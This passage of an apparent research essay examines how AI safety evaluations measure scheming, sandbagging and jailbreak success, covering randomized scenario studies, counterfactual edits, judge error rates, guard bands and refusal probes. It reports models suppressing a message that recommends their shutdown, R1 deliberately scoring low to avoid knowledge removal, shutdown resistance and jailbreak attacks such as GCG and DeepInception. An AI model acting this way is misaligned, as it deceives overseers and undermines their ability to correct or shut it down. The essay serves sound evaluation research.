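Much research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, relies on a few striking scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which they say relied too heavily on anecdotes and attributed human traits too readily. Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly in response.

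The researchers tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one, an assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. They call such suppression "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning that a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. They prefer this term to "misaligned" because the cause may be harmless.

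The researchers varied 12 features independently and at random over 628,653 runs. They classed six as strategic because a model pursuing its own goals should respond to them:

- a stated goal for the model
- a conflict between that goal and what people want
- a threat to the model
- human review of its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether people could read its reasoning

The six non-strategic features were instructions against misalignment, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, irrelevant filler, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning.

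Logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up each feature's effect on the log-odds, then showed how well the features predicted behaviour. Let S be the improvement in the fit from the strategic features alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and T the improvement from all twelve. The strategic share is

(S + T − N) / (2T)

This share is the average of two reasonable measures: what the strategic features explain alone, S/T, and what they add once the other features are included, (T − N)/T. The overall share was slightly above half. The researchers reported individual shares for 17 models, most of them between 30% and 70%, and left out six because the data were inconclusive.

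AISI calls the even split "somewhat arbitrary", since a different choice of features could have changed it. The date and the reasoning label had little effect on behaviour. If the researchers had replaced them with two instructions that affected behaviour more, the strategic share would have been lower for the same models. The researchers also counted a stated goal as strategic, although a model that simply follows instructions would respond to it too. That feature had one of the largest effects, so moving it to the other group could change the split considerably.

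A stated goal and a goal conflict each raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. In separate analyses of each model in each environment, 92% of the large effects from these two features were in the expected direction. Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences. But the prompts often conveyed this feature subtly, while they sometimes included several paragraphs about goal conflicts and threats.

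Even a very large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because of the deadline. Järviniemi and colleagues found nothing obviously misaligned in the reasoning they read.

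The researchers also had to create the behavior they wanted to study, because their first versions usually produced none. They describe how this can make an argument circular. Suppose researchers revise a scenario that includes a threat to the model until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. They may attribute the drop to the threat, but they chose a version that happened to produce misbehavior with the threat in it, so almost any change would probably lower the rate.

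To limit this problem, they judged each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between features fairer but doesn't make the scenarios typical. Some models remained far from the boundary in most scenarios. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of the 11 and a rate of 30% in the other, so the features' estimated effects on its behaviour come almost entirely from one scenario. In that scenario, the model compiles a review and may fail to flag a wrong automated decision, sometimes because it is confused about the task.

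AISI's summary says the results support the claim that earlier one-off cases partly reflected genuine misalignment. The study itself is more cautious and says its data provide no direct evidence on whether the models have misaligned goals. That caution seems right, because a model facing a goal conflict could be pursuing its own ends, following the goal in its instructions or hesitating over a confusing request.

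### What did the edit change?

An edit that has a large effect may also have changed something the researcher did not intend to change. Singh and colleagues call counterfactual probes their most effective way to test explanations, but say that an edit is rarely right the first time.

One experiment, for example, tested whether Kimi disclosed the investors' risks because it thought the company was breaking the law. It used a similar scenario in which the surveillance helped a government relocate people to make way for infrastructure. Kimi disclosed the problem in 62% of runs. Adding a general statement that the company's operations were lawful lowered the rate to 33%, while citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%.

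The edit was meant to remove a reason for disclosure, but it also seems to have added a reason against it. Another model that read Kimi's reasoning judged that legality contributed to the decision to keep quiet in 43% of runs with the general statement, compared with about 20% in most of the other versions with a legal statement. The drop from 62% to 33% therefore doesn't measure the share of disclosures that depended on a belief that the company was breaking the law.

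In another experiment, R1 took an arithmetic test and found a document warning that developers would remove some of its knowledge instead of deploying it if it scored above 50%. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, although the behavior looks like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that the user did not want a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same edits lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

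For R1, this divides the odds by about 35, far more than a typical neutral edit probably would. The researchers conclude that misunderstanding explains nearly all of the behaviour. This is probably right, but the edits made several changes at once, including removing a sentence about deployment, lengthening the document and moving the threat into a list of past changes. These changes could also have made the threat less noticeable.

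A researcher who keeps rewriting an edit until the behaviour disappears may end up with a version that works by luck, much as a red team does when it rewords a request until the model complies. The researcher should therefore test the final edit on scenarios that weren't used to develop it.

For the tampered maths test, evidence from other methods makes the self-consistency explanation more convincing than the change of culprit could alone. When Singh and colleagues repeatedly replaced the sentences about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning, its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. They also considered whether R1 simply trusted a note more when it came from itself, but R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates with either culprit.

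Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on humanlike misalignment often skips such checks. They distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has harmful effects, and evidence of what causes it. In their view, a claim about causes needs both an intervention and tests of other explanations. They cite a study that attributed models' resistance to shutdown to self-preservation, and a later investigation that traced much of that resistance to unclear instructions and incentives to finish the task.

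A control edit that changes something irrelevant is a useful check. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When the models compared applications with identical content, they declared a tie whether the differing detail indicated race or a hobby. The order of the applicants had as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured. In an audit that always listed one group first, this effect could have looked like bias.

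Gupta and colleagues also discuss the objection that high standards of evidence could delay action against catastrophic risks. They reply that a single demonstration can justify monitoring or further investigation, as long as researchers don't present it as proof of a model's motives.

### Why study scenarios near the boundary at all?

If researchers assign a feature at random in an unusual scenario and keep everything else fixed, a reliable difference between the two versions still shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour there. This holds even if they searched for the scenario, provided they collect new data for the comparison and didn't tune the scenario with only one version in mind.

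Researchers also need the fewest runs to measure a shift in the margin when they use scenarios near the boundary. The table shows roughly how many runs of each version they need for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 at the usual 5% significance level.

| p before | p after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 80,000 |

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changing one detail of a prompt can distinguish explanations that the rate of a behavior alone can't. If a model resists shutdown, it might be protecting itself, or the researchers might have built a prompt that could push it into almost anything. Varying only the threat helps to separate these possibilities. Likewise, if a new model interferes with shutdown less often, it may be less inclined to protect itself, or less inclined to interfere with any process that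 people set up. Researchers can test this by comparing how often it interferes when doing so would save it and when it wouldn't.

To find out whether a cause operates more widely, researchers must repeat the comparison in scenarios with different content and starting rates. Goal conflict shifted behavior in the same direction across AISI's environments, which is stronger evidence of a wider effect than a large change in any one of them.

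## How the cutoff for counting a failure changes the result

The judge that decides whether a response counts as a failure has its own decision boundary, in addition to the model's. Some responses are plain refusals and some are complete recipes, but others hedge, leave out a step or turn the request into a joke. The judge's cutoff determines which of these count as failures.

### Moving the cutoff moves the decision boundary

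Suppose a model refuses a request in 40% of runs, gives a vague partial answer in 30% and complies fully in the other 30%. If partial answers and full compliance both count as failures, p is 60% and the margin is 0.4. If only full compliance counts, p is 30% and the margin is −0.8. Changing the cutoff moves the prompt across the decision boundary, even though the model is the same.

The cutoff can also reverse a comparison between two models.

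| | Partial answers | Full compliance | Failure rate if both count | Failure rate if only full compliance counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

The two rules give different results because they measure different things, not because anyone misjudged a response. The right rule depends on the harm, because half a recipe for a nerve agent may be dangerous but half a fake restaurant review probably isn't.

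### What judge errors do to a rate

Judges also make mistakes. Let a be the true failure rate under whatever definition the evaluator has chosen. The judge flags a share TPR of the real failures (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the harmless outputs (the false-positive rate). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The table applies this to a judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs.

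| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | none |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 99% |

When failures are rare, most of the measured failures are false alarms. A developer who cut the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would see the measured rate fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%, and might wrongly conclude that the change had little effect.

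*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect, and that judges still make errors after researchers improve the judges' instructions or train them on human labels. The exception is the one true rate at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel, which is 33% for the judge in the table. But an evaluator would need to know the true rate already to know that the errors had cancelled.

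Errors by a judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and flags 30% of its harmless outputs, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

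An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from outputs that people have labelled, and for rare behaviours a small error in the false-positive rate can make the estimated true rate badly wrong. If the judge in the table flags 5.85% of outputs, the formula gives a true rate of 1% with a false-positive rate of 5%, 2.2% with a false-positive rate of 4%, and a negative number with a false-positive rate of 6%. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled harmless outputs.

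### False alarms add up over repeated runs

A judge accurate enough for a one-shot rate can be useless for an any-of-K rate, because every extra run is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K runs follows the same formula as the chance of at least one failure, with the false-positive rate in place of p. Over 100 runs, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 63% of the prompts that never truly fail. Over 10,000 runs, the limit in Hughes and colleagues' text experiments, a false-positive rate of 0.01% gives the same 63%.

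The errors won't always be independent. If a model refuses a request in the same words every time, a deterministic judge will flag all of the refusals or none. The formula fits better when the responses vary a lot, as they do at high temperatures or when a search keeps changing the prompt.

One way to reduce false positives is to count a prompt as failing only after three flags in 100 runs. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate, this rule wrongly counts 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 63% when one flag is enough. But even if the judge catches every real failure, the rule misses about two thirds of the prompts that truly fail in 1% of runs. The evaluator can avoid these extra misses by keeping the one-flag cutoff and having a person check the flagged outputs. For 1,000 harmless prompts with 100 runs each, that person would read about 1,000 outputs instead of all 100,000.

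### Eight judges, one set of responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on identical outputs, so only the judging could differ. The judges were a list of 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with each of four sets of instructions. The outputs were 1,040 responses that two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, gave to harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand.

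All eight judges agreed on 928 responses (89%), calling 918 harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 failures that the researcher had labelled. The judges therefore disagreed on four fifths of the failures, which are the cases that determine the failure rate.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Failures missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
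| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The GPT-4o judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 found a failure rate of 4.6%, the same as the researcher's. But it missed 16 failures and raised 16 false alarms, so a third of its flags were wrong. An evaluator who compared only the totals would not have noticed these errors, because they cancelled out.

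That result used a cutoff of 3. When Wan and colleagues counted only the maximum score, as some published studies do, the rate fell to 1.3%. Another GPT-4o judge scored outputs from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across the cutoffs they tried because its scores clustered at the two ends. The choice of cutoff matters most when many outputs score near it, just as rewording a prompt matters most when the prompt lies near the model's decision boundary. Publishing the scores would show how many outputs the judge scored near the cutoff, but finding out how close the model was to responding differently may require measuring the model's internals.

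Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. Llama 2 was more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation, and that difference was significant. The researcher's labels showed little difference between the models.

Both judges made more errors on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures but only 5 of Llama 2's 22, and most of the failures it missed on Llama 3 were fake news, fake reviews or other misinformation. OpenAI Moderation raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3 and 11 on Llama 2. It processes the response without the request, and nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It seems to have flagged these responses because they named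 what the model was refusing to help with.

Some of the disagreements reflect different standards rather than errors. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what the request asked and producing something that could cause harm, and judges weigh these differently. Under the researcher's own rule, steps towards a weapons or hacking goal counted as a failure even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

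Many published studies don't state these choices. Of 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

Large differences can remain whichever judge is used. The success rate of a second attack ranged from 66% to 97% across the eight judges, but it was far higher than the first attack's rate under every judge. The choice of judge matters most when the differences are a few percentage points, as is often the case between two well-defended models. The error counts also depend on one person's labels, and another person might have used a different cutoff.

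### Accuracy on the contested cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges barely beat guessing when they assess attacks. People labelled 6,642 responses from four open models. The researchers then tested four judges on a subset in which half of the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

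A better cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers measured how often a judge called JailJudge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on a cutoff. On one model's responses, it ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50%.

In Wan and colleagues' data, the same HarmBench classifier was right about 97% of the responses. The gap is probably due mainly to how Schwinn and colleagues chose what to label. People saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed the ordinary refusals that almost any judge gets right and kept the harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The near-chance figures therefore describe contested cases, not all outputs. On the 112 responses where Wan and colleagues' judges disagreed, the classifier was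 right about 80% of the time. A judge that called every response harmless would have scored 95% on the full set, so the classifier's 97% is only a small improvement.

Most of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but it reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless, and calls the split relatively balanced. The counts are almost certainly right. People scored the responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and the paper reports that each higher score was less common than the one below it. Scores of 3 to 5 therefore can't make up more than 60% of the responses, so the harmful share must be 22%.

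A judge can make few errors overall even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and the judge flags every harmful response. If it also flags one in 280 harmless responses, only 22% of the responses it flags will be real failures.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is crude because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. It also lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

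Adding more judges helps only to a degree, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The researchers also propose testing only on requests that are easier to judge. Average accuracy rose to 70% on 41 of their 100 requests, but they picked those 41 for their high accuracy, so some of the gain may be luck. Leaving out the hard requests also narrows the range of behaviour tested.

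### A judge that disagrees with itself

A language model judge that samples its verdicts can give the same response different verdicts on different occasions. Monteuuis and colleagues compared a rule that counts a success after one harmful verdict with one that requires ten out of ten. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the two rules gave identical rates.

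The drop therefore came from the judge's randomness, not the model. The identical rates also suggest that all ten verdicts concerned the same response. If so, the test gives little evidence about whether the model would answer similarly again. The judge's temperature had a large effect under the ten-verdict rule. For one attack, the success rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. The test set was small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

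Monteuuis and colleagues describe rates based on a single verdict as inflated. But the ten-verdict rule can undercount failures. A judge that recognises a certain harmful response 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would remove most of the randomness without undercounting such responses. Setting the temperature to zero makes a verdict repeatable even when it is wrong.

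### Pass marks for whole models

Evaluators use another cutoff when they turn a model's overall failure rate into a pass or a fail. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails in less than 5% of runs, and the model fails 20 times in 500. The measured rate of 4% is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. This interval assumes 500 separately chosen prompts. If the evaluator ran 50 prompts ten times each, it would usually be wider.

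The middle column of the table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass by failing fewer than 25 times in 500 runs. The last column shows how often they would pass under a stricter rule.

| True rate | Passes with fewer than 25 failures | Passes with at most 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 3% | 99% | 57% |
| 4% | 85% | 15% |
| 5% | 47% | 2% |
| 6% | 15% | 0.1% |

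Under the simple rule, a model with a true rate of 6% has a 15% chance of passing. If the developer can reverse the red team's stopping rule, repeating the test on fresh prompts and stopping at the first lucky pass, the chance rises to 56% over five attempts.

### Guard bands

People who inspect measuring instruments and manufactured parts face the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology that reproduces the standard JCGM 106, uses the term "simple acceptance" for passing every item whose measured value is within the limit. Under this rule, the decision has up to a 50% chance of being wrong when the measured value is very close to the limit.

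The guide's remedy is a guard band, a gap between the limit that the item must meet and the stricter value that the measurement must meet. For an upper limit, the width is

w = limit − acceptance limit

A common choice is w = 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. For a rate of 5% measured over 500 runs, u is about one percentage point, so the acceptance limit is about 3%, or 15 failures. This is the stricter rule in the table.

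The guarded test often fails models that meet the standard by a small margin. A model with a true rate of 4% is within the 5% limit but fails the guarded test 85% of the time. More runs make this error less common. With 5,000 runs, the acceptance limit rises to about 4.4% and the same model passes 92% of the time.

Guard bands can also protect the party under inspection. In one of OIML's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more. Anyone accusing a developer of releasing a model above its limit should leave a similar gap. With w = 2u on each side of the 5% limit, 15 or fewer failures in 500 runs would show that a model meets the limit, and 35 or more would show that it doesn't. Twenty failures would support neither claim,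 so the evaluator should run more tests.

A guard band doesn't protect against a biased judge. OIML's guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for known systematic errors, and more runs won't remove those errors. If a judge with the error rates that the HarmBench classifier had in Wan and colleagues' test measures a failure rate of 4%, the true rate is about 6.1%. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, it is about 2.2%. A measured rate of 4% could therefore come from a model on either side of the 5% limit. These error rates come from only 48 failures and would differ on another test, so a developer would have to measure the judge's errors on its own model's outputs.

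### Buffers in developers' safety frameworks

The December 2025 *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* from xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. The framework gave no number of runs and no guard band for either condition.

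It also left open whether the first limit applied to one attempt at each question or to many. A model that answers every restricted question in 4% of runs would meet the limit on a single attempt, but would far exceed it over 50 attempts.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier framework with the same limits, faults xAI for not specifying whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. It also objects to how xAI treated Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the limit had no exception for coding models. A buffer doesn't help much if the developer can decide after the test that the limit doesn't apply.

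The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June calls for "a margin of security" and "appropriate safety margins" when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. These margins are the same idea as a guard band, but the framework doesn't specify their size, and its rules for accepting a risk no longer include a numerical pass mark. Without a stated limit, margin and number of runs, outsiders can't check whether a model passed.

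Other thresholds concern what a model can do and can't be reduced to a failure rate. An earlier Anthropic policy relied on a safety buffer in case testers had underestimated a model's abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research ability, but added a caveat about confidently ruling it out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. A developer applying guarded acceptance to such a decision would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer could confidently rule that out.

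## Measuring how far a model is from the boundary

A pass or a fail doesn't show how close the model came to the opposite result. Evaluators can measure that distance by calculating a margin from the model's probabilities, by changing one feature of a prompt step by step until the behaviour switches, or by making random changes to an input and counting how often the result stays the same.

### Margins from the model's probabilities

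An evaluator who can see token probabilities can tell a narrow refusal from a firm one, even when greedy decoding makes the outputs look the same.

The refusal preference margin, from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, is the simplest measure of this kind:

log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

The evaluator supplies a request, a written refusal and a written answer. The margin is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the answer. Each log-probability is the sum of the logs of the text's token probabilities, so the evaluator needs no random sampling or judge. The paper uses the margin to explain why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Training on harmful requests changes the model's parameters in a certain direction. If that direction is more similar to the direction for learning to refuse the harmless request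 than to the one for learning to answer it, a small training step also raises the margin for the harmless request.

That argument depends only on changes in the margin. The margin's sign means little, because longer texts usually have lower probabilities. Suppose a model gives each token a probability of 50% in both a 10-token refusal and a 200-token answer. The refusal then has a log-probability of −6.9 and the answer has one of −138.6, so the margin favours refusal by 131.7. But the probability of that refusal is only 0.1%, and the model may comply in nearly every run by writing other answers.

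In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed texts with a method called Temporal Logit Observability. They list 21 words and phrases that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and 26 that suggest refusal, such as "Sorry" and "policy". Before the model generates each token, they average the ten highest logits among the tokens from each list and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. The resulting scores form a curve that shows how the balance changes as the model writes.

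The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three attacks, using 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. One attack was GCG, another put the request into a fixed template called DeepInception, and the third built up to the request over several turns. They placed the successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average score for all the harmful requests in that combination and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same attack format.

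| Model and attack | Success rate | Position before the response | Position during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DeepInception | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, GCG | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 |

DeepInception on Llama and GCG on Mistral had almost the same success rate, but their scores differed. When DeepInception succeeded, the balance of words during the response was close to that for a harmless request. When GCG succeeded, the balance stayed near the average for harmful requests. In nine pairs of combinations of attack and model, the two success rates were within five percentage points of each other, but the median distance between the two positions was 0.57.

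Some of that distance is probably noise. A distance can't be negative, so random error alone would separate two combinations with identical true positions. In three of the nine pairs, each combination has only three to five successful attacks, and those pairs include the two largest distances, both above 3. The scale also compresses the positions of attacks that usually work, because their successes make up most of the harmful average. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time, its successes can lie only a fifth as far from that average as from its failures.

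The average score over the first five tokens predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simple check for refusal keywords reached 0.75, a difference within the margin of error. The score's AUC ranged from 0.96 for GCG on Llama to 0.52 for the multi-turn attack on Qwen.

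By the fifth token, a model has often begun to refuse or comply, so the score before the first token is closer to a measure of distance. However, that score's AUC was only 0.68, and its zero point is in the wrong place. The average score favoured compliance in all 12 combinations, including three in which fewer than 10% of the attacks succeeded.

The fixed English word list is another weakness, because a model may refuse in other words or another language. The method also splits phrases into tokens, so the "1" in "Step 1" counts towards compliance wherever it appears. Under two of the three attacks on Qwen, the score moved the wrong way relative to an internal measure of refusal. The method needs logits for far more than the 20 most likely tokens, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

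### Refusal can weaken late

A margin measured early can mislead because it may change before the model answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at one token and estimates the chance of a refusal. In several models with weak safeguards, the probe's score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where the model ends its reasoning and moves to the answer. Qwen3-Thinking, which had stronger safeguards, showed little or no drop.

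The probe may partly detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its training examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning would then show only that the model had recognised the subject. But the drop in the score seems to affect behaviour. When the researchers switched off a small set of components that lowered the score, attacks on the poorly aligned models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

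Internal scores also need recalibration when the prompts change. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but 43.9% in six languages with little text online. A harmfulness score developed on the first group still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the six languages, but harmful requests scored lower, so a cutoff that worked in English could miss them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language often improved the cutoff.

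Recalibration won't help if the score stops separating the two groups. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an internal measure of honesty that was almost perfect on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997, but whose AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions.

### Response curves

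An evaluator can also find the boundary from outputs alone, by varying one graded feature such as the pressure on the model or how explicitly a request states its purpose. The evaluator runs each level many times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

Here x is the level, t is the threshold at which p is 50%, and k is the slope, which sets how sharply the behaviour switches. The margin is k(x − t).

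Psychologists have long used such curves to study perception. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that read images. The researchers showed each pattern ten times at each contrast level. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which a model reported seeing the pattern half the time.

Suppose a tester runs a scenario 50 times at each of seven levels of pressure, and the true curve has a threshold of 4 and a slope of 1.5. The failure rate climbs from 1.1% at level 1 to 50% at level 4 and 99% at level 7. The 350 runs are enough to estimate the threshold to within about 0.23 and the slope to within about 0.3, with 95% confidence.

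Most of the information about the threshold comes from the middle levels. Let y be 1 if a run shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood of that result is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and it changes with the threshold at a rate of −k(y − p). Statisticians define the information in a run as the average square of this rate. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information is

k² p(1 − p)

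Information about the threshold is greatest when p is 50%. If the slope is known, the standard error of the threshold is one over the square root of the total information.

| Margin | p | Runs needed to match one run at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| −2 or 2 | 12% or 88% | 2.4 |
| −4 or 4 | 1.8% or 98% | 14 |
| −6 or 6 | 0.25% or 99.75% | 101 |

In the example, levels 3 to 5 supply 83% of the information about the threshold, and levels 1 and 7 together supply 3%. Cases near the boundary are therefore the best evidence of where the model switches.

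Results at the boundary are much poorer evidence of what the model does elsewhere. To predict a rate far from the threshold, the tester also needs the slope. The information a result gives about the slope is (x − t)² p(1 − p), which is zero at the boundary and greatest at margins of about −2.4 and 2.4, where p is 8% or 92%.

Even all 350 runs leave a wide range of predictions for the failure rate at level 0, where there is no pressure. The true curve gives a rate of 0.25%. But the data are compatible with slopes from about 1.2 to 1.8, which give rates from 0.8% down to 0.07%, even if the tester has the threshold exactly right.

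The curve itself may also have the wrong shape at the ends. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the general form used in perception experiments:

p = γ + (1 − γ − κ)F

F is an S-shaped curve, γ is a floor, and κ is how far the top of the curve stays below 100%. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs for reasons unrelated to pressure, its rate at level 0 is about 0.75%, three times what the simple curve predicts. In the tester's 50 runs at level 1, this floor would raise the expected number of failures only from 0.5 to 0.8.

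*ALINE* (2025), a system that learns which trial an experimenter should run next, mostly chose levels near the threshold when estimating the threshold and slope, but chose extreme levels when estimating the error rates at the ends.

### Robust, or merely far from the boundary?

Response curves can show whether a feature has no effect or whether the prompts were too far from the boundary for an effect to appear. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fitted them to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, several of them at more than one reasoning setting. The graded feature was each model's own view of a moral dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated from ratings under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The models then answered yes or no in paired forms, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Writing v for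 the model's view, the curve for the chance of endorsing the action is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v ± d)/w))

where d is how far the form of the question shifts the threshold and w is the width of the transition, so the slope is 1/w.

Three of the configurations looked almost unbiased on average, though for different reasons, and an evaluator who looked only at the averages would have called all three robust. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas near its threshold, so a shift would have shown up clearly, and the estimate of d for the answer word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its threshold, and the fit suggested two large biases in opposite directions, one towards "no" and one towards the option listed first. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (w = 0.03) that d could not be estimated precisely from the data.

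### When a response curve fails

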